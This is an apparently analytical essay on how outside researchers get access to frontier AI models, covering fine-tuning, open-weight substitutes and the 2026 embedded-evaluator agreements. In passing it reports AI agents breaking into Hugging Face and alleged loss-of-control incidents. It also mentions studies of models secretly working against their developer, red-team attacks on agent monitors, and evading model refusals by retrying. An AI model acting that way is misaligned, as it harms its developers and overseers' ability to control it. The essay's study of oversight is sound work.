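The 2024 survey found no fine-tuning or deep access to the frontier models of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, except that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. This was an individual favour, and other researchers had no process for requesting the same access.

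Prefilling, which lets users write the start of a model's reply, has become less available, as fine-tuning has. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to customers for skipping introductions, keeping a role-play character consistent, and getting answers in a fixed data format. Safety researchers use it to test whether a model will correct a false statement at the start of its reply, or continue a reply that begins by complying with a harmful request. The Claude 4.6 models reject prefilled replies, and cormierjohn reports the same error with Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. Anthropic directs customers to another feature that fixes the data format, which meets the main commercial need but doesn't help with either experiment.

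Losing even a small setting can limit what outside researchers can test. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that customers could switch off thinking on Claude Opus 5 at most of its effort settings, but that Opus 5.5 always thinks. A researcher who wants to know whether thinking makes Claude more honest can compare Opus 5 with and without it, but can't repeat the comparison on Opus 5.5.

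In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, the participant who recalled OpenAI's generosity with the GPT-4 base model added that developers were less willing to share helpful-only models. Another participant thought that access to any unreleased model might now need government approval. Evaluators have had better access recently. METR had it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and four assessors should get it under OpenAI's November agreements.

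### Three levels of access for evaluators

The EU's code of practice tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they match to three standards mentioned in the code:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | Standard in the EU code |
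|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Replies, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters that can be switched off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 ("grey-box") | Also fine-tuning, output probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
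| AL3 ("white-box") | Also all activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines | Comprehensive, including a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Gradients show how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its performance on a chosen goal. They help an evaluator search systematically for inputs or internal changes that bring out a hidden behaviour, instead of guessing at prompts. Charnock and colleagues recommend the third level for models with a large jump in abilities, when the release decision depends on the results.

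Access has usually fallen short of these levels. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often got only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had about one week, a quarter of the time the lowest level requires. No company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, or more detail about training data than the lowest level requires. No outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model, though on open-weight models such methods had uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting missed.

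Charnock and colleagues relied on public reports, so they may have missed access that some evaluators had. They consider the second level "clearly within reach". But their evidence that this level is the state of the art includes fine-tuning and output probabilities that OpenAI offered in 2023, and a few months after their paper OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service. Evaluators can still negotiate for fine-tuning privately, but they can no longer count on using a service that OpenAI maintains for its customers.

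### Why developers hold back

Developers worry first about losing their secrets. An API that keeps the weights private can still reveal much about the model if it returns enough detail. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights. Even knowing a model's size can help competitors by giving them a target. Access to raw chains of thought also makes distillation easier, which is why Anthropic tries to stop customers from extracting Claude's.

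Fine-tuning adds a risk of misuse, because a customer can train away a model's refusals. Davies, Winsor and colleagues show in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that checking training examples one by one for harm has basic limits as a defence.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to map the security risks of outside evaluation. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with funding from Google, and drew on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. They list seven risks:

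- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that persists when it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks separately for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure, and assign each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. This is more useful than treating all access as a single risk. Accounts that expire automatically address the last risk on the list, whatever the evaluator is studying. Reconstruction is harder to prevent, because an evaluator can learn too much from data she is allowed to see. A developer could therefore let a small nonprofit fine-tune its model fairly soon, under tight account controls, but still have good reason to refuse access to full activations.

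Hurel and colleagues argue that without a shared standard, developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators cannot do good assessments. A standard would spare both sides from negotiating each arrangement from scratch and reduce the engineering work, though someone at the company would still have to build the interface, secure it, and help researchers when it breaks.

Companies readily pay such costs for features that customers want. Tessl, a software company, recalls in a post on the shutdown that OpenAI's 2025 guide for businesses recommended fine-tuning as the "tailored option". Tessl attributes the shutdown partly to better models, which need less fine-tuning to do what a business wants. But one customer, who posted OpenAI's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money and thought the decision hurt the main appeal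 of its services.

Researchers' need for fine-tuning doesn't shrink as models improve. To find out whether training a model to cheat at coding also makes it lie about other things, a researcher has to train it to cheat, however well it follows instructions. But a company that looks at its sales will see falling demand for fine-tuning and close the service. By default, a research feature is likely to last only while paying customers want it for another purpose.

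Customers also want some of the features that researchers need. Developers sell both small, cheap models and large ones to meet customer demand, and researchers can compare them to see how behaviour changes with size. The comparison is imperfect because the models may differ in other ways. Bucknall and Trager cite a paper in which researchers chose not to compare two OpenAI model families because they could not tell whether the extra training they were studying was the only difference. By contrast, a bank that uses a model to sort its mail has no use for activations, the numbers inside the model, so access to them has no market beyond researchers and evaluators.

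### Could distrust of employees help outsiders?

The commenter on Nardo's post who separated access for study from access for use gave a reason to be somewhat more optimistic. As models get more powerful, companies will want to depend less on trusting their staff and to have systems that stay safe even if an enemy gets an employee's access. That gives them a reason to build fine-tuning APIs that leak fewer secrets and resist misuse. Once those APIs exist, giving outside groups access to them becomes relatively easy. The commenter expected companies to move this way because of stronger models, larger and less trusted workforces, government pressure, and AI that can help build the software.

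Companies will plausibly trust insiders less, partly because many of their "insiders" are now AI agents, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A company has good reason to let such agents run training experiments without giving them access to the weights.

The necessary interface also looks feasible to build. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* describes a service for fine-tuning open-weight models that lets users do many kinds of research without direct access to the model. The post suggests that developers could use the same design to reduce the number of researchers, human or AI, who can access sensitive weights. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes a similar practice in computer security, where companies build safe administrative APIs so that engineers don't usually need to run arbitrary code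 on live machines.

But as the same commenter pointed out, a company can also respond to distrust by giving fewer people access. Thirty trusted people may not need an elaborate interface, and outsiders would gain nothing from that restriction.

The argument is also weak where it moves from employees to outsiders. An employee who probes the company's defences risks losing her job or being arrested, as *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI* points out, so she can't keep trying as an anonymous customer can. Employees may also already know the model's size and how the company trained it, so an internal API may show details that an external one would have to hide. This second difference applies to any outsider, but the first matters less for safety researchers than for the general public, because a developer can check who they are, make them sign a contract and cut them off.

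The commenter also worried that fine-tuning APIs might still leak sensitive knowledge and create a significant risk of misuse, and that companies might never provide access even if doing so became easier. But the commenter thought a company could give outsiders access without much extra risk if they were far fewer than its employees, say a fifth as many. That depends on how risky each outsider is. If each is as risky as an employee, the total risk rises by 20%, but if each is five times as risky, perhaps because a nonprofit has weaker computer security, the total doubles.

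The biggest gap in the argument is that it doesn't explain why a developer would want to offer access. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service even though it had already built it and had customers for it. The closure doesn't refute the commenter, because that service was open to almost anyone and so was harder to protect than one for a few known groups would be. But it does show that a company may stop offering a feature after paying to build it. Better internal security would make it easier for a developer to agree to safety researchers' requests, but without outside pressure the developer has little reason to offer access.

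### How much does missing fine-tuning matter to other researchers?

A researcher who only wants a model's help with her work may not need to fine-tune it. Nardo therefore ranked the lack of fine-tuning last among the five sources of a gap. Developers presumably train their internal models thoroughly for their own tasks, such as coding and cybersecurity, and Nardo expects much of that skill to carry over to outsiders' tasks. If so, an outsider with the internal model would work only a little faster by fine-tuning it.

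Policy and conceptual research differ more from what developers train for, so models may help less with them. Nardo doubts that fine-tuning would fix this, because the limit is the model's abilities, not outsiders' lack of tools. If this becomes a problem, Nardo recommends that outsiders build tests and training tasks for this work and ask developers to use them to improve their models.

Commercial demand for fine-tuning has fallen, which fits Nardo's view, since businesses with unusual tasks also seem to manage with the standard model more often than before. The advice to build training tasks is less convincing. A developer would welcome a good coding task because customers pay for better coding. It gains much less from a model that is better at judging arguments about AI policy, and training a model to do that would use chips that could improve a product instead.

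Nardo's list of outsiders also includes engineers who train classifiers to catch misbehaving AI. For them, a fine-tuned model is the product of the research. If they can't fine-tune a frontier model, they have to prompt one to act as the classifier, or download a weaker model and train that.

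## Can open-weight models make up for missing access?

A researcher who can't fine-tune a frontier model can instead download an open-weight model, fine-tune it, read its activations and prefill its replies. Nobody has to approve her project, and companies publish weights mostly for commercial reasons, so open weights do more than anything else to bring outside researchers' default access closer to that of lab staff. A foreign researcher also keeps her copy if the US government restricts American models again, as it did in June.

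The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can't change or retire a model that people run themselves. A researcher can therefore rerun an experiment on a fine-tuned open model years later.

Researchers who use open models also avoid many of the safeguards that hinder control research. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but complied when the testers tried again. A control team blocked by both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could probably get an open model to plant flaws in the team's test programs.

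Open weights don't include the training data or earlier checkpoints, which the developer may keep private. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so many researchers have to rent access from a hosting company. Smaller models lag further behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

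### How far do open models trail?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured the lag for each day by taking the open model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and counting back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

This test is lenient because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind on scores alone, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlap so much that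 the test could count Kimi K2.6 as having caught up. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

AISI tested only the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But in October 2026 Epoch AI, using its own index of cyber abilities, estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

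CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

The true lag may be longer still. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. But part of the difference may come from the hosting companies that private testers may use to keep their questions secret, since these companies can serve a worse version of the model.

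### Adding the deployment lag

These estimates compare open models with closed models that are already released. Insiders had the closed models earlier, so the deployment lag adds to the gap. If an open model matches a closed one released 4 months ago, and the developer's staff had that model 1.1 months before release (the known minimum for GPT-6 Astra), the open model matches what the staff had 5.1 months ago.

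Kokotajlo estimates a 2x coding uplift in August 2026, with the extra speed doubling every five months. By those estimates, the extra speed was about half as large 5.1 months earlier, so an outsider relying on an open model that far behind the frontier would have an uplift of about 1.49x. Someone using the frontier model would code roughly 1.34 times as fast as the outsider (2 divided by 1.49).

The table repeats the calculation for longer lags, and for the arrival of the Automated Coder, when Kokotajlo expects an uplift of 20x.

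| Estimate of the open-weight lag | Behind released models | Behind insiders | Gap in August 2026 | Gap when uplift reaches 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's main estimate | 4 months | 5.1 months | 1.3x | 1.9x |
| Epoch AI's stricter test | 6 months | 7.1 months | 1.5x | 2.5x |
| Main estimate doubled, for private benchmarks | 8 months | 9.1 months | 1.6x | 3.1x |

Even the shortest lag fails Nardo's 1.2x test. The gap would be smaller for work that models speed up less than coding.

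The figures apply to someone who uses only open models, but most outsiders can also buy access to closed ones. When Fable 5 was off the market in late June, the closed model Opus 4.8 was probably a better substitute than the open model GLM-5.2. Open models help most when a closed model's safeguards block the work or when the experiment needs the weights. They would matter much more if developers stopped selling access to their best models.

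Open models have at least become good enough to be useful assistants. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast.

### Which findings carry over to closed models?

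Researchers who study an open model usually want to learn about AI in general, or about the closed models most people use. How much they learn about either depends on the kind of result.

If a model can do something dangerous, stronger models usually can too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. A stronger closed model could presumably do the same if its safeguards allowed it. Failure is weaker evidence about stronger models, because a task that GLM-5.3 can't do may be easy for Claude. AISI similarly warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

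Methods developed on open-weight models carry over to closed models with extra work. Suppose a researcher trains a lie detector on an open model's activations. The detector fits only that model, so in practice Anthropic, or an evaluator it gives access to Claude's activations, would have to train and test a new one for Claude. The outside researcher can publish her method, but she can't test whether it works on Claude.

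Measurements of one model's behaviour or defences are the least likely to apply to other models. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by trying again, but that tells us little about whether the same method would work on Fable 5, which has separate classifiers. How often Claude deceives its users depends on how Anthropic trained it, so a researcher can use a rate measured on GLM-5.3 only to form a hypothesis about Claude. She could then test it through Claude's API if the experiment needs only text inputs and outputs.

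Distillation may make some open models more informative about closed ones. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which tested GLM-5.2, suggested the model may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". The claim is unproven, and Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. If it is true, GLM-5.2 may have picked up some of Claude's habits along with its skills, but researchers can't tell which habits without knowing what Z.ai trained the model on.

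### Why companies publish weights

A company behind the frontier loses less by publishing its weights than the leader would. Customers have little reason to pay full price for a closed model six months out of date, but many will try a free one, and other developers can build on it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, Chinese companies then came to see their own open releases as research tools and a way to catch up with American competitors.

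A developer can still sell access to a model it gives away, because most customers don't own the hardware to run it. Investors don't seem to mind that Z.ai gives models away. CAISI reports that the company's revenue was only $105 million in 2025 but had doubled every year since 2022. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

National strategy probably also encourages China's open releases. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China despite a government AI plan five years earlier, according to Stanford HAI. Widely used open models give China influence over what the rest of the world builds on. They also appeal to foreign companies that don't want to depend on a service another government can shut off.

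The leading American companies have less to gain from publishing weights, and the models they publish are mostly weaker. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it began selling GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google publishes its smaller Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. The French company Mistral has published weights since 2023, but the open models that AISI and CAISI judged strongest in 2026 were Chinese. Whether open weights can give outside researchers equal access therefore depends largely on a few companies in China, and even there Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API.

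### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of a policy that could stop it from releasing the weights of its most advanced models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the four risks it covers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three tiers for each risk:

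| Tier | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risks against DeepSeek's "red lines", reduce them, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also show, in an internal written record, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

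When DeepSeek tests a model it may publish, it will leave out the filters that protect its online service, since those filters don't come with the weights. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that DeepSeek will consider releasing L2 models in stages. If a risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

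The strictest tier applies once an open model catches up with the closed frontier. DeepSeek can stay below that tier by continuing to trail the frontier, but a model that caught up in hacking alone would need the extra safety case. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) points out that DeepSeek approves online access and downloads separately, so it could sell a model through its API and keep the weights. Outsiders could then use the model, but they couldn't fine-tune it or study its activations, which is what makes open models valuable for research.

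It is hard to guess how often this will happen. The ethics committee will have at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams and will invite outside experts when necessary. The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, and the safety record is internal, so outsiders can't check whether the company applies the policy strictly. DeepSeek says it is still committed to open weights and has not announced that it will withhold any particular model. According to the Russian newspaper АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July that even the most powerful models would be open, but that promise now has conditions.

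According to the Bulgarian report, two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have published advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities. This makes the models safer to give away but less useful for studying AI hacking. The report also cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety test results. DeepSeek's policy is therefore a large change from normal practice, and others may not follow it.

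### Can followers keep up?

Computing is the biggest long-term problem for open-weight developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation helps open-weight developers make up for this, so the identity checks and API restrictions that American companies have introduced against it could make open models lag further behind. If those companies stopped selling their best models, open-weight developers would have nothing new to distil. They might gain customers and revenue, but they would have to do much more of the research themselves. Open-weight models would therefore be a weaker substitute for access when outside researchers needed them most.

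Misuse could also end open-weight releases suddenly. As AISI notes, a developer can't withdraw published weights or monitor private copies, so a serious attack using an open model would put pressure on governments to restrict later releases.

The AI newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will remain in "perpetual catch-up" but stay close behind in coding, where developers can train on public code and check the results automatically. That would help outside researchers who mainly write software more than those who need a model's judgement on open-ended questions.

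Open weights set a lasting limit on the gap in access for study, because nobody can recall the copies researchers already have and many experiments on how training changes behaviour don't need the newest model. They limit the gap in access for use only as long as companies keep publishing better open-weight models. If companies stopped, a researcher with GLM-5.3 would keep her current uplift, and the gap would double every time insiders' uplift doubled.

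## What has made companies open up to outside researchers?

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but outsiders need the company's permission to examine an unreleased model from Anthropic or OpenAI. In autumn 2026 both companies gave that permission to a few organisations. If they did so for ordinary commercial reasons, other researchers could expect more access without campaigning for it. If they were responding to demands for scrutiny from politicians, researchers and the public, the access is an exception to the default and may end when those demands fade.

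### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). The company also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*).

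OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The research lab Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help monitor and debug training runs.

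| Company and assessor | People | Access | Length | Limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Unknown | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff | Four months | OpenAI chooses the staff and can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
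| OpenAI: METR | Unknown | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unknown | A second, broader assessment depends on further agreement | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Unknown | Selected public and unreleased models, alignment tests and their results, some researchers | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about internal-only models |
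| OpenAI: Goodfire | Unknown | Model internals | Unknown | Unknown | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. CNA reports that evaluators in the second tier will get less access than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the first tier, the lowest, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after that review.

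### How the agreements came about

Companies had been giving evaluators more access for some time. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, and says neither model should be regarded as audited. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR ran a much more ambitious pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. In March, a METR employee also finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, which METR reports uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

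The companies therefore had reasons to invite outsiders before the summer, when AI agents caused a series of security incidents that made the question political. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay that called for slower development and proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him and promised evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

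At the end of September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation, describes the accord as a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no rules for how evaluations should work. The accord therefore can't explain why Anthropic gave METR much broader access than OpenAI gave anyone, since both companies had signed it.

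OpenAI said in November that its agreements supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, though OpenAI doesn't say that in the sentence ITPro quotes. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge, and suspected the company of retreating to the weaker of its two promises.

The EU had already asked for outside evaluation in its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's call for "appropriate" access is vague. Its one clear number is 20 business days for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found that developers often allowed much less time.

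The autumn agreements go well past 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks come to 30, and Apollo's four months to more than 80. If the code had been the main cause, the companies would probably have moved towards 20 days and stopped there. The code may still have helped by making outside evaluation a normal part of releasing a model, so that Amodei's proposal extended something the companies already did. It could also matter more later, because a company can't cancel European rules when its priorities change.

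### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Within a month of promising independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over it. In the Reuters investigation, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. They feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

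Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it said it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

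OpenAI's reply still allows the company a good deal of control. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluation firm could not publish confidential information without the company's consent, and much of what the public needs to know is confidential. For example, METR studied internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees for its November report on Anthropic's research, which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Those estimates would show competitors how well Anthropic's research is going, but outside researchers need them to work out how quickly risks, and insiders' uplift, are growing.

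The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that evaluators analyse a developer's internal incidents, test whether its agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

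Some of the precautions under discussion would conflict with those requests. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would make it hard to interview anyone in private. Another was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but there are few experienced evaluators, and each would learn about only one company at a time.

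The companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its public infrastructure, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A nonprofit that held an unreleased model's training records would be a more attractive target.

The terms that Anthropic accepted are a real gain for evaluators over earlier practice. In 2025, OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about tests on released models but required prior approval to publish anything from before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Anthropic now can't veto METR's findings, and METR can tell readers when it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

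Outside researchers who have the right to publish still feel pressure to be invited back. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits, because they found gaps in the data. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents had affected their decisions on drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

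### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and many researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes her on the value of interviews, saying employees "help you find your blind spots".

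Apollo's terms show how OpenAI controls those conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the Apollo team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

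METR wanted to survey misalignment broadly but will examine only one training run. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR had suggested that independent researchers should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment teams.

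The sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled hearing auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised more. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint, since an employee who studies safety doesn't normally need permission to ask a colleague a question.

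OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

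The lack of standards is a weak explanation for the shortfall, because Anthropic had no standards either when it offered METR more access a month earlier. Ahmad's point is stronger, because METR could use records and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to learn things it couldn't learn from the finished model, such as whether a bad behavior appeared early or late in training. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has broken Altman's promise, but he still calls the investigations valuable and the partners credible. He also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

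### Principle or good business?

Arguably, people inside and outside the companies brought about this access deliberately. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators when no US law required them, and Anthropic then accepted terms that gave up some control over its reputation. OpenAI's agreements suggest that Anthropic could have satisfied the accord with much less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that METR's study of the company's research speed began "well before" the September pledge and is separate from it. That makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's openness as a quick response to bad publicity.

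The timing supports a more commercial reading. Anthropic made its agreement while preparing to sell shares to the public, in what Scripps News said could be the biggest such sale ever. OpenAI announced its agreements in the same week that California sued it, alleging that 80 incidents had shown a "loss of control". OpenAI was already seeking trust before then. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company hopes that inviting outside experts will "foster trust" in its evaluations and safeguards. Hosting outside evaluators is also cheaper than the alternative of pausing a large training run, which leaves expensive chips idle or forces a company to reschedule them. Six evaluators need desks, laptops and some of the staff's time.

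Investors might reasonably want outside evaluators too. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that an AI model going rogue is a real business risk and that oversight helps a company last. If enough customers and shareholders agreed, companies might pay for outside checks as they pay for fire inspections.

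Companies probably opened up both because outsiders demanded scrutiny and because they wanted to win trust, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more. The distinction matters less than it seems for predicting default access, since access given to win trust also depends on outside demand for scrutiny.

A company's motive for opening up affects how long the access lasts. A company that wants trust will offer the least access that earns it, and will lose interest once an evaluator's reports hurt its reputation more than they help. A company that wants to find its own mistakes has a reason to keep the evaluator even after an embarrassing report. METR's November finding was mildly awkward for Anthropic, because it described research accelerating in the same weeks that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.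 His response is encouraging, but METR hadn't accused the company of breaking a promise or hiding an incident.

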